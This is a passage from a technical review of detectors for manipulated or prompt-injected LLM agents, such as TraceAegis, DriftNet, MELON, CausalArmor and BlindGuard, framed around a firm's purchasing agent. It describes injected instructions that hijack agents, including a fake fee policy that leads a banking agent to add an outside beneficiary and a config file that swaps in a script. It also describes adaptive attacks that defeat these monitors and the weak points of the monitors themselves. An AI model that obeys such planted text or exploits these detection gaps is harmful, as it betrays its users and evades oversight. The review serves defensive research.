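| Model in TraceAegis, procurement test | Unfamiliar sequences found (of 150) | Wrong content found (of 150) | False alarms (of 300, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 150 | 64 | 65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 150 | 130 | 18 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 150 | 109 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 150 | 129 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 150 | 130 | 21 |

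Every model detected every unfamiliar sequence, but they differed in how well they judged meaning, and the false alarm rate ranged from 1 per cent with Gemini to 22 per cent with Gemma. An operator adopting the method would have to measure this rate again with its own model and traces. Even a 7 per cent false alarm rate would be a heavy burden where manipulation is rare.

To find out what each part of the design contributes, Liu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time in the clinic scenario. They report the effect as *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

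F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With DeepSeek-V3, F1 was 0.965 for the full system, 0.908 without the conditions and 0.756 without the levels. The drop without levels came almost entirely from false alarms. The system still found 90 per cent of the abnormal traces, but its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.650. By the same calculation, that means about 146 false alarms on 300 normal traces instead of about 10. The rules had also become muddled. One merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single pattern and left the oncology visit out of its final condition.

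The most realistic evidence comes from an exercise at a technology company, where a *red team*, a group that tests its own organisation's systems by attacking them, targeted an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. The red team hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would fetch. In some runs the instructions made the agent write its report before verifying its findings, and in others they replaced an ordinary web link with a script. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences, or 94.3 per cent. The exercise produced no false alarm rate, and the agent had a fixed five-stage workflow, which makes steps taken out of order easier to detect than in open bargaining.

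None of these tests included a counterpart, such as a seller's agent that argued or bluffed. The abnormal traces came from users' requests, tool responses and planted files. Liu and colleagues tested something fairly close to the planted sentence, but they did not test a false certificate. If the firm's agent has no registry to consult and accepts the seller's word, the false claim might satisfy the rule's condition.

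### Metadata and content compared

Levels and units describe the structure of a trace, and TraceAegis performed badly without them. Zavrak tested a different set of attacks and reached almost the opposite conclusion about what matters.

His detector turns a session into a graph. Each tool call is a node, and links join two calls if they are consecutive or if the result of one reappears in the arguments of the other. One version describes each call by metadata only: the tool's name, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments, and the length of the reply. Another converts the text of the arguments and results into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks, such as managing files or a calendar.

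Zavrak compares the versions by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The metadata version reached 0.640 and the content version 0.917. XGBoost, a simpler, standard program that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.975 using only the average and maximum of each session's embeddings, with no information about the order of the calls.

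Differences in the attacks explain most of the difference from TraceAegis. The RAS-Eval attacks mainly swap arguments or falsify results without changing which tools the agent chooses, while half of the abnormal traces in the TraceAegis test have unfamiliar sequences. The pump firm's problem is closer to RAS-Eval, since a seller who misleads the purchasing agent usually wants it to make an ordinary purchase from a different supplier. An operator who is allowed to record only metadata would probably detect little of this manipulation.

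Even with content, small changes were hard to detect. The graph detector caught 87 per cent of attacks that altered both arguments and results, 82 per cent of those that altered only results, and 37 per cent of those that altered only arguments. Zavrak points out that replacing one file path or document number barely moves the embedding. Replacing one seller's name with another is a similarly small change. The exact rate for argument-only attacks is uncertain because there were only 57 such sessions and the breakdown comes from a single training run.

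The way a tester divides the data can make a detector look much better than it is. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, and the metadata version scored 0.898. When he tested it on tasks that were not in the training data, it scored 0.640, because it had mostly learned which tools belong to which task. The content version dropped less, from 0.992 to 0.891 for the type of network he used in this comparison. The same difficulty with unfamiliar tasks arises when a purchasing agent that has only ever bought seals is asked to buy a motor.

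The high scores of detectors that read content could partly come from recognising one model's style, because the normal sessions come from eight language models but all the attacked ones come from glm-4-flash. Zavrak showed that glm-4-flash sessions can't be identified from metadata, but they might be identifiable from the text of the replies. A test using only glm-4-flash sessions would show whether style contributed to the scores, but the dataset has too few normal sessions from that model. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784, with a detection rate of 61 per cent and a false alarm rate of 21 per cent.

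### Detectors that learn from labelled errors and attacks

An operator may want to know whether something went wrong and at which step. In *TrajAD* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the TraceAegis team) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to determine both. They took successful traces, inserted a fault at a chosen step, and had another model continue from there as if nothing had happened. They therefore knew where each fault was without anyone having to label it. The dataset has 63,484 traces, half of them faulty.

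The faults are the agent's own mistakes. It reasons badly or calls the wrong tool, repeats steps that achieve nothing, or carries on when the task is finished or impossible. TrajAD had a precision of 82.9 per cent and a recall of 82.5 per cent, compared with 79.1 and 69.0 for the same model without the training. It located the fault correctly in 53.8 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent for the untrained model. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right step and roughly described what was wrong there. Liu, Zhang and colleagues required the description because models scored as high as 71.5 per cent on the step number alone, often by guessing.

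A manipulated agent might make none of these mistakes and still pay too much. TrajAD is more likely to help with side effects of manipulation, such as when a counterpart keeps an agent bargaining long after it should have stopped. The agent is then meant to return to the step before the fault and try again, which works for an unfinished search but not for a payment that has already gone out.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trains its detector on actual prompt injections. The detector classifies a recorded trace as a whole, then labels each step as benign, as the point where the injection entered, as hijacked, or as containing an injection that the agent resisted. In one example, a banking agent looks up the fees on a loan, and the reply includes a supposed policy that all applications need verification by an outside address. In the next step, the agent adds that address as a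 beneficiary. The fee lookup is the injection point, and adding the beneficiary is the hijacked step.

DriftNet represents each step by an embedding of the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result. It adds four numbers that show whether the arguments contain an email address or web link from outside the user's known contacts. A neural network of under two million parameters processes all the steps together, so it can connect a hijacked action with an injection several steps earlier. DriftNet does not need access to model internals, but unlike TraceAegis, it needs the agent's stated reasoning and a contact list.

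The test used 1,722 traces from tasks that did not appear in training. DriftNet found 763 of 775 successful attacks and raised 14 false alarms on the other 947 traces, a false alarm rate of 1.5 per cent. It identified the exact injection point in 98.7 per cent of the attacked traces. A simpler detector that counts outside recipients, suspicious keywords and similar features found only 57.9 per cent of the attacks. When the agent obeyed the injected instructions for only a step or two and then returned to its task, the simpler detector found 11.1 per cent of attacks, compared with 98.6 per cent for DriftNet.

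Eight of the 14 false alarms were ordinary benign traces. The other six were *hard negatives*, legitimate traces that Pinjari and Saint-Germain included because they resemble attacks, such as one in which the agent handles a real security warning. None of the 14 came from the 218 traces in which the agent read an injection and ignored it. Twelve had a predicted probability of attack above 0.99, so raising the alarm threshold would barely have reduced the number of false alarms. Nearly all of the 12 missed attacks had predicted probabilities similarly close to zero, although in nine of them the step that supposedly carried the injection contained no readable instruction.

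Six of the false alarms came from web tasks, where legitimate browsing also leads to addresses outside the user's contacts. This would be a serious weakness in purchasing, where every seller is outside those contacts. The pump firm would have to replace the contact list with a list of sellers it has used before, and a purchase from any new seller would still look suspicious.

The data probably also contributed to the near-perfect scores. One language model, Llama-3.3-70B, generated every trace, both normal and attacked. Each trace belongs to an invented user with an invented employer and contacts, and these settings are linked to the labels. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that the setting alone is enough to tell attacked traces from the rest 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. DriftNet's embeddings include names and addresses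 that could reveal the setting. This might have raised its score for whole traces, but it can't explain how DriftNet finds the exact step, since the setting is the same throughout a trace. The traces are also short, with at most 11 steps, and none of the attackers adapted to the detector.

### Attacks and tools the detector has not met

Behavioural baselines are attractive mainly because they might catch a kind of manipulation nobody has seen before. The four designs differ in how far their training and tests support this claim.

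| Design | Learns from | Attacks or faults in the data | Kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Normal traces | About 50% | All attacks |
| Zavrak | Labelled normal and attacked sessions | 86% | The tasks used for testing |
| TrajAD | Labelled normal and faulty traces | 50% | One field of work, in a separate test |
| DriftNet | Traces with a label on every step | 45% | The tasks used for testing |

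Only TraceAegis works without attack examples, so every attack in its test was new to it. Someone still has to confirm that its reference traces are normal. The same team designed its two checks and the two kinds of abnormal trace in the test, and each check closely matches one kind, so the test gives limited information about attacks that fit neither kind.

The other three need labelled examples, and none was tested on a type of attack or fault that had been left out of its training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues came closest when they trained TrajAD without any tasks from embodied AI, where an agent acts in a simulated physical space, and then tested it on those tasks, but the types of fault were the same as in training. Its F1 was 83.1 per cent, against 83.8 with full training, but it located the fault in only 38.3 per cent of cases, down from 52.5. DriftNet has learned to recognise injected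 instructions, and nothing in its results suggests that it would notice when a counterpart had talked an agent into a bad price.

Zavrak also tried a compromise, training a network first on normal sessions and then on a small number of labelled attacks. This did no better than training on the labels alone, and with 5 per cent of the labels it did clearly worse, with an AUROC of 0.556 against 0.707. The result doesn't rule out other ways of learning from normal sessions.

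*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* compares systems including Skynet, whose evaluation comes closer to the test an operator would want. Skynet learns only from benign traces, and its evaluation includes types of anomaly that were not in the training data. Praetor is the only system in the comparison that was tested against adaptive attackers. Its testers also replaced 20 per cent of the tools, but only in benign traffic.

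Unfamiliar tools can defeat a detector even when nobody is attacking. A simple profile might count how often the agent calls each tool that appeared in the training data. If a session uses only new tools, every count is zero, and the profile contains no information about what the agent did. A detector can reserve a placeholder for unknown tools, but it learns nothing about the placeholder if every tool in the training data is known. In some versions, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* therefore hides a fifth of the tool names at random during training. An operator who builds a profile from its own traces can address the problem more directly by repeating the test runs with each new tool before the agent uses it with real sellers.

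## Tracing a changed decision to the agent that caused it

An unusual trace may contain messages from a dozen sellers, and an alarm doesn't show which of them, if any, changed the purchasing agent's choice. The pump firm can narrow down the cause by keeping a separate baseline for each seller and testing whether a seller's share of orders has shifted. It can then use a replay test to find out what changed the choice.

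### A baseline for each seller

For each seller, the firm needs to know how often its agent chooses that seller and how much it pays compared with similar offers. Both figures should come from orders for the same kind of part, with similar quantities and deadlines, for which the seller made an offer. Otherwise a seller of shaft seals would seem to gain influence whenever the firm needed more seals.

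Suppose seller S normally wins 20 per cent of comparable orders and has won 19 of the latest 50, or 38 per cent. If S still had a 20 per cent chance of winning each order, the probability of 19 or more wins would be:

P(X ≥ 19) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(50−k) ≈ 0.0025, summed from k = 19 to 50

Here X is the number of wins, and C(50, k) is the number of ways to pick k orders out of 50.

The firm noticed S only because it checks every seller, so a one-in-400 result is weaker evidence of a change than it seems. If the firm tests 300 sellers at that threshold, it should expect 300 × 0.0025 = 0.75 false alarms in each round, even when no seller has changed anything. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 53 per cent if the sellers' results are independent. To get that chance below 5 per cent, the firm would need a threshold of 22 wins for a seller like S, and 19 wins would then not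 raise an alarm.

The calculation also treats the 20 per cent as exact. If that figure comes from a hundred past orders, S's true rate could easily have been 25 per cent all along, and the probability of 19 or more wins would then be about 0.029, more than ten times as high. The 50 orders may not be independent either. If ten of them belong to one large repair job, the agent may have repeated its first choice.

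S may also have become cheaper. Suppose the agent picks S half the time when S has the lowest price and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If S is cheapest in a quarter of the orders, it wins 20 per cent of them. If S cuts its prices and becomes cheapest in 70 per cent, it wins 38 per cent, or 19 out of 50, although the agent decides as it did before. The firm should therefore compare S's earlier and recent win rates at the same price position, such as when S is not the cheapest. A rise in that rate would be harder to explain by price, though splitting 50 orders leaves few in each group.

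### Replaying the orders

The firm could have a person or a language model read the 50 traces and name the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a reader of a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want any claim that something an agent read caused its behaviour to be supported by a replay test.

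For S, this means replaying the 50 orders with its prices but without its free text. If S's share falls back towards 20 per cent, the text changed the choice. If it stays near 38 per cent, the cause is more likely to be the price or another feature of the offer that the firm left unchanged, such as arrival order. Order could matter because the agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market strongly favoured the first proposal.

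The replay should start at the final choice, because the firm can't rerun the sellers' agents. If the replayed agent asked a seller a new question, the record would contain no answer. But a replay that starts there can miss the effect of S's text if the text persuaded the agent to stop looking before it contacted anyone else. The recorded choice would then include only S's offer, and the agent would probably pick S with or without the text. The firm can catch this only by also checking how many sellers its agent contacted.

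The firm has to replay both the edited and the unedited orders, several times each, and compare the results. It singled out S because S's count was unusually high, but part of that may have been chance, since the agent's choices vary between runs. In that case S would fall back towards 20 per cent on a second run even with its text intact, and a firm that replayed only the edited orders would wrongly blame the text. With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 9 percentage points, half the 18-point effect the firm is looking for. Five runs of each would reduce it to 4 points or less, but would require 500 replayed choices.

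Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this kind of control to test whether one model can repair another's failed task in a simulated retailer's back office. They replace one action, let the original agent continue five times, and subtract its success rate in five further runs that repeat the original action:

repair effect = (successes with the new action ÷ 5) − (successes with the original action ÷ 5)

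The second term removes the successes that the agent would have had anyway, and it was often needed. Only 41 of 65 recorded successes were repeated in at least four of five restarts. Recorded failures were more consistent, with 62 of 78 repeated at the same rate, partly because Canale and Soulis had selected tasks that the agent failed repeatedly.

A replay can also differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed procedure in place of a language model. They saved 24 intermediate states, restored identical copies and let the procedure continue. The copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them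 would not have revealed the problem. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When they restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

They recommend that anyone who uses replays report how often an unedited replay matches the live run. Exact replay may be impossible with a model rented over the internet, but the firm can still compare rates. If the unedited replays give S 38 per cent of the orders, they reproduce what happened. If they give it 25 per cent, either the original count was partly due to chance or the replay omits something, such as a change to the model since the orders were placed.

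### What removing the text takes away

S's text may truthfully say that S has seals in a local warehouse and can deliver them by Thursday. An employee who needs them by Friday would want the agent to use that information. When the firm deletes the text, S loses orders for a good reason, but the replay shows the same fall as it would for an invented certificate. An empty listing might also make the agent less likely to choose S, whatever the deleted text said. For such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest a placebo that replaces the original text with neutral text of the same length.

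The firm could instead remove one claim at a time, first the delivery date and then the certificate. This can mislead when either claim would have been enough to win the order, because removing just one changes nothing. Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to handle a similar problem among the steps of an agent's run. These average the effect of each item over the possible combinations of the others. The method has so far been validated only on synthetic examples. It would also take a lot of computation here, because four claims have 16 possible combinations, so an exact calculation for 50 orders with five runs each would require 4,000 replayed choices.

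Another option is to replace the text. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3 for teams of cooperating agents. C3 holds everything before a decision constant, samples alternative messages from one agent, and measures how the outcome changes. The pump firm can't sample messages from S's agent, but it could insert the text S used before its share of orders rose. That would keep most of the ordinary product information and test only what S had changed, although the firm would need to update old delivery dates and stock levels.

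The firm could also place S's text under another seller's name to test whether the agent responds to the content or to the apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same claim appeared to come from a different source.

These edits cannot show whether a statement is true, so someone still has to check the claims that changed the decision against evidence from outside the conversation, such as the certifier's own register.

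### Published methods for tracing tool calls

Several research teams have built similar tests into defences against prompt injection. These tests examine each proposed tool call before it takes effect, so they need far less data than a seller's record over 50 orders. They are also narrower in scope, checking only whether outside text caused that particular call.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time without the user's task. In this run, the agent sees the tool results it has collected and a neutral request to summarise them and carry out any instructions they contain. If it makes nearly the same tool call as in the original run, the call evidently didn't depend on the user's request, and MELON raises an alarm. MELON compares only the calls, because the agent's accompanying remarks may differ even when it follows the same planted instruction.

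Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine normal tasks, a rate of 9.28 per cent. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real risks rather than errors. They also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 72.73 per cent of these, the attack worked through the agent's written reply, which MELON doesn't check, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

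Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove the user's request and each piece of outside text in turn, and measure how much each removal changes the probability of the proposed action:

Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Y is the action, C is everything the agent has read, and X is the part removed. If a piece of outside text contributes more to the action than the user's request does, CausalArmor cleans that text, deletes the reasoning that followed it, and asks the agent to choose again. It runs this check only before consequential actions, such as sending or writing something. Many hosted models don't provide the probabilities, so a smaller model calculates them all in one batch.

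One of its tests, on the DoomArena benchmark, resembles a marketplace. An attacking model reads the conversation between a retail agent and a customer, then plants instructions in the product catalogue. With Gemini-3-Pro as the retail agent, 88.87 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence and 3.65 per cent with CausalArmor.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the outside text instead of removing it. The standard version turns structured data, such as a payment command, into ordinary sentences. It also turns direct address into reported speech, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter version also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The rerun keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed, so small differences cannot build up between the two runs. If the proposed call does not reappear in some acceptable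 form, AttriGuard blocks it.

The rewritten text is used only for this check, and the agent keeps working from the original. In a test by He et al. with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 70.59 per cent of normal tasks, but only 61.76 per cent when it acted on the rewritten text alone, so even careful rewriting lost information that the agent needed.

The table shows the main results. *Attack success* is the share of all attacks that achieve their aim. The total includes attacks that would have failed without any defence, so attack success does not directly give a detection rate.

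| Method and model | What the test changes | Attack success, without → with defence | Normal tasks completed, without → with defence | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | Hides the user's task | 16.06% → 0.24% | 80.41% → 68.04% | About twice the model fees |
| CausalArmor, Gemini-3-Pro | Removes each input in turn | 88.87% → 3.65% | 73.57% → 70.96% | 1.38 times the running time |
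| AttriGuard, Llama-3.3-70B | Rewrites outside text | 15.48% → 0% | 59.78% → 54.35% | About twice the tokens, three times the running time |

The three rows use different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A fall in completed tasks is also only an indirect sign of false alarms. AttriGuard's largest fall was about 20 percentage points, for Llama-3.3-70B on travel tasks, which took up to 18 tool calls. He et al. attribute this to the agent's unstable behaviour. Its choices varied between the original run and the replay even on harmless input, and AttriGuard misclassified the variation as an attack.

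A defence that blocks most fixed attacks may block fewer once attackers adapt. He et al. gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. With Gemini-2.5 Flash as the agent, attack success rose from zero to 82 per cent against MELON and to 6.6 per cent against AttriGuard. He et al. built AttriGuard, so an independent repetition would be useful.

### When honest information looks like an attack

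A purchasing agent has to rely on what sellers tell it, and a test of influence may treat this reliance as suspicious. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the user doesn't give her account number, the agent has to look it up with a banking tool. The tool's answer then influences the payment, but the user still chose the recipient.

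Ahad and colleagues built 24 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same authorised action, but one necessary detail came from the user in the first and from a legitimate tool in the second. They scored each case with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure because they had no access to the original code. With both scoring models, the second case looked more like an attack than the first in all 24 pairs. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one.

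Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem. When set to flag no authorised actions, the measure caught only 25.0 per cent of unauthorised actions with Llama as the scorer and 37.5 per cent with Gemma. With the threshold at zero, CausalArmor's default, the Llama version caught 75.0 per cent of unauthorised actions but also flagged 62.5 per cent of authorised ones. These cases were designed to isolate a weakness, so the false alarm rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

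They also ran AttriGuard 240 times on authorised actions and 240 times on unauthorised ones. It blocked 47.1 per cent of the authorised actions and 36.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard automatically allows a call that also appears in the replay, and unauthorised calls appeared there more often. AttriGuard still helped in complete tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it.

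Nearly every order the pump firm places depends on a price that a seller supplied, and the firm lets its agent choose the seller. An order to S is therefore authorised, however S won it. Methods like these work best against a planted instruction that leads to something nobody asked for, such as a payment to an unrelated account. They would probably miss the false certificate. MELON's second run hides the request for seals, so the agent would have no reason to order any, and AttriGuard's rewriting keeps the claim that the certificate exists.

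### What the platform can see

A seller's baseline also depends on who or what is acting for the seller. If S replaced its sales clerk with an automated agent last month, the change in its messages and response times could account for some of the shift. Sellers don't have to announce such a change, and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) points out that schemes in which agents identify themselves are voluntary, so a malicious operator can stay silent.

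Wang and colleagues looked for evidence in how visitors use a website. They built a site with flight-booking, shopping and forum tasks, ran seven browsing agents on it 1,000 times each, and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, some repeatedly deleted and retyped it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such habits detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detector identified only one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people. The method also can't detect agents that connect through MCP or a similar interface and never use a mouse.

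The pump firm can't apply this method to S, because only the marketplace receives S's clicks and keystrokes. The classifier identifies the type of agent, not its owner, so two sellers that use the same product would probably look alike. The marketplace would still need account records to tell whether one company controls both.

The platform's larger advantage is the number of orders it can compare. If S's share rises from 20 to 22 per cent, the firm will see about one extra win in 50 orders, which it can't distinguish from chance. Across 5,000 orders from all buyers, the same rise is about 3.5 standard errors from the old rate. The platform can also see whether S gained orders from every buyer or mainly from those whose agents use one particular model. A gain from every buyer would fit a price cut, while one confined to a single model would suggest text that influences that model, since susceptibility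 differs so much between models.

The platform can compare S's messages with its sales to expose a false claim that only two boxes remain, which no single buyer can check. It can also run a live experiment by showing S's free text to a random half of buyers and hiding it from the rest. Both groups would face the same current prices and competitors, conditions that a replay of old orders can only imitate. However, the buyers who don't see the text would still miss the true information in it.

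The platform doesn't normally see the instructions that the pump firm gave its agent, the agent's private reasoning, or the agent's purchases elsewhere. It may know that S's share has doubled but not that the firm told its agent to prefer certified sellers, so it may not think to check the certificate. Its interests may also differ from the buyer's. If it earns a commission on every sale, it has less reason to investigate a seller whose sales are rising.

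## Comparing agents with their peers in a shared system

An operator that runs several agents on the same task can compare each agent with the rest of the group instead of with its own past behaviour. Suppose the pump firm has eight agents assess a new seal supplier. They read one another's conclusions over three rounds and then vote. Seven say that the seals can't withstand the heat in a boiler pump, and one insists that the supplier already has approval. That agent stands out even if the firm has never assessed this supplier before.

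This kind of baseline needs no record of earlier assessments, and it adjusts by itself when the work changes. If the firm moves from seals to motors, all eight agents start writing about motors. The drawback is that whatever most agents do counts as normal.

### Turning a conversation into a graph

These detectors represent the group as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge runs from one agent to another if the second reads the first one's messages. In a chain, each agent passes its messages to the next. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which don't message each other directly. Researchers also test trees and random networks.

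The detector converts each agent's latest reply into an embedding and measures how far it lies from the others. It can compare the agent with its neighbours, with every other agent, or with the topic of the conversation, which it represents as the average of all the replies. The last two comparisons give nearly the same result under the usual measure, cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction. An agent's average cosine similarity to the whole group depends only on how closely its embedding matches the group's average direction.

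A graph that records only who wrote to whom can miss whether the recipient had asked for the information, which may affect whether it accepts a false claim. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted a false claim when a peer sent it, but adopted the same claim when it came back from a sub-agent they had asked to look something up.

### How BlindGuard scores an agent and cuts it off

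Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, describe a detector that learns only from normal conversations. It starts with three pieces of information about each agent:

- the embedding of the agent's own reply
- a weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings
- the average embedding of the whole group

A small neural network combines the three into one list of numbers, z. The group average is included because several neighbouring compromised agents may agree with one another but still differ from all the other agents.

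The network has no attacks to learn from, so BlindGuard makes imitations. It picks some agents at random from a normal conversation and adds noise to their embeddings:

x′ = x + 0.8 × ‖x‖ × u

Here x is the original embedding, ‖x‖ is its length, and u is a random direction of length 1. Training then teaches the network to place unaltered agents close together and altered ones far away. In use, the anomaly score of agent i is its average similarity to all N agents, with the sign reversed:

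s_i = −(1/N) × Σ cos(z_i, z_j), summed over all agents j

BlindGuard flags the agents with the highest scores and removes their links. In the next round, the others answer again without reading the flagged agents' messages. Miao and colleagues describe this as blocking messages in both directions, although their formula removes only outgoing messages. Either way, the flagged agent keeps its tools, so the pump firm would have to block its payments separately.

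The training improves detection only modestly. When Miao and colleagues applied the same score to the raw embeddings, without a trained network, the AUROC on one set of prompt attacks was between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the layout. BlindGuard scored between 0.75 and 0.86, but the raw embeddings did slightly better in the random layout. Much of the signal seems to come from finding the reply least like the others.

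### Detection scores with three attackers among eight agents

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SAIGuard* that these tests usually have eight agents, three of them compromised. In a *prompt attack*, the attacker rewrites the compromised agents' instructions to make them spoil the group's answers to common-sense, general-knowledge or maths questions. In a *tool attack*, the compromised agents misuse tools, for instance to steal private data. In a *memory attack*, they work from false records of earlier conversations. Each test uses all four layouts, usually with GPT-4o-mini as every agent.

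Miao and colleagues compared BlindGuard with G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that learns from labelled examples of compromised agents. G-Safeguard's AUROC was never below 0.93. BlindGuard's ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 and exceeded 0.80 in 11 of 24 combinations of attack and layout, although they describe it as above 0.80 in most cases.

These scores need some translation, because the detector always flagged exactly three agents, the true number of attackers. They appear to come from those yes-or-no flags instead of a full ranking. If c is the average number of real attackers among the three flagged agents, then:

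AUROC = ½ × (1 + c/3 − (3 − c)/5)

All 24 of BlindGuard's scores fit this formula for a test of 60 conversations. By that formula, its average AUROC of 0.79 means it found about 74 per cent of the attackers and cut off about 15 per cent of the honest agents.

An operator would not know the number of attackers in advance. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed score threshold, which worked about as well in chains and trees. But in the star and the random network, the success rate of memory attacks rose from about 9 per cent to 15 or 16 per cent.

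Another problem with a fixed quota is that it cuts off three agents even when all eight are honest. In a test without attackers, this lowered the group's accuracy by less than two percentage points. A group can still vote on a quiz question without three of its members, but the pump firm has only one invoicing agent, so cutting it off would leave no agent to do the invoicing.

BlindGuard outperforms G-Safeguard when the attacks are unfamiliar. Miao and colleagues trained both detectors on data from the prompt attacks and tested them on memory attacks. Labelled examples had given G-Safeguard nearly perfect results on the attacks it had seen, but on the memory attacks its AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, not much better than guessing. BlindGuard scored between 0.73 and 0.79.

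### Words, roles and messages not yet delivered

When a long reply is represented by a single embedding, one harmful sentence can go unnoticed. To address this, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built XG-Guard, described in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, which also scores individual words by their distance from the conversation's topic. It learns what belongs to a topic from normal conversations, by comparing each agent with the topic of its own conversation and with the topic of a different one.

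The attackers' words are part of the average that represents the topic, so they can distort it. To counter this, XG-Guard weights the word scores according to their agreement with the scores for whole replies. When Pan and colleagues replaced this weighting with a plain average, the AUROC for tool attacks in a tree fell from 0.996 to 0.483, slightly worse than guessing.

The table averages their results over the four layouts. The last two rows use the same calculation as above.

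| Test | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack, common sense | 0.779 | 0.897 | 0.996 |
| Prompt attack, general knowledge | 0.832 | 0.932 | 0.990 |
| Prompt attack, maths | 0.666 | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Tool attack | 0.858 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG data | 0.813 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Memory attack, common sense | 0.743 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| Attackers found (calculated) | 73% | 94% | 98% |
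| Honest agents cut off (calculated) | 16% | 3% | 1% |

XG-Guard also shows which words raised an agent's score, such as a phrase asking for someone's personal details. This would help an employee judge the alarm, though Pan and colleagues found that XG-Guard sometimes highlights punctuation.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares each agent with its job description instead of the group. Its graph has nodes for tools as well as agents, and the edges record the contents of each message or tool call. A language model drafts lists of normal and dangerous routes through the graph, and security experts correct them. During operation, other models check individual agents and messages, while the system looks for known dangerous routes. If a route looks suspicious but every step on it seems normal, the system refers the case to a person.

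SentinelAgent caught two attacks on an email assistant and one on a general-purpose team of agents. These demonstrations don't provide a detection rate. He et al. decided against treating every unexpected route as an attack because it would cause too many false alarms.

BlindGuard and XG-Guard act only after an agent has replied, by which time it may already have leaked a password. SAIGuard checks each message before delivery. It adds the message to a simulated copy of the graph, estimates how its influence would spread over several rounds, and measures how poorly the result fits the patterns it learned from clean runs. It raises an alarm when this error exceeds a threshold:

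threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The median and the MAD (the median distance from the median) come from errors in clean runs. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. SAIGuard then blocks a harmful message from outside, or asks the sender to write a message again if someone altered it on the way. The sender stays in the group.

Averaged over four types of attack, including one that alters messages in transit, the attack success rate was 34.6 per cent without a defence, 20.3 with BlindGuard, 17.4 with G-Safeguard, 16.5 with XG-Guard and 5.4 with SAIGuard. The largest difference was in memory attacks, where the rate was 39.0 per cent with XG-Guard and 3.4 with SAIGuard. However, BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard share several authors and much of the same test, so these results don't confirm one another independently. None of the tests includes a counterpart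 that bargains for its own side.

### When most of the group has changed

Pan and colleagues state the assumption behind these comparisons openly, which is that most agents in a conversation are benign. A simple case shows how much depends on it. Suppose a share m of the agents is manipulated. Two agents in the same camp have similarity a, and two agents in different camps have a lower similarity b. The gap between an honest agent's average similarity to the group and a manipulated agent's is then:

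gap = (1 − 2m) × (a − b)

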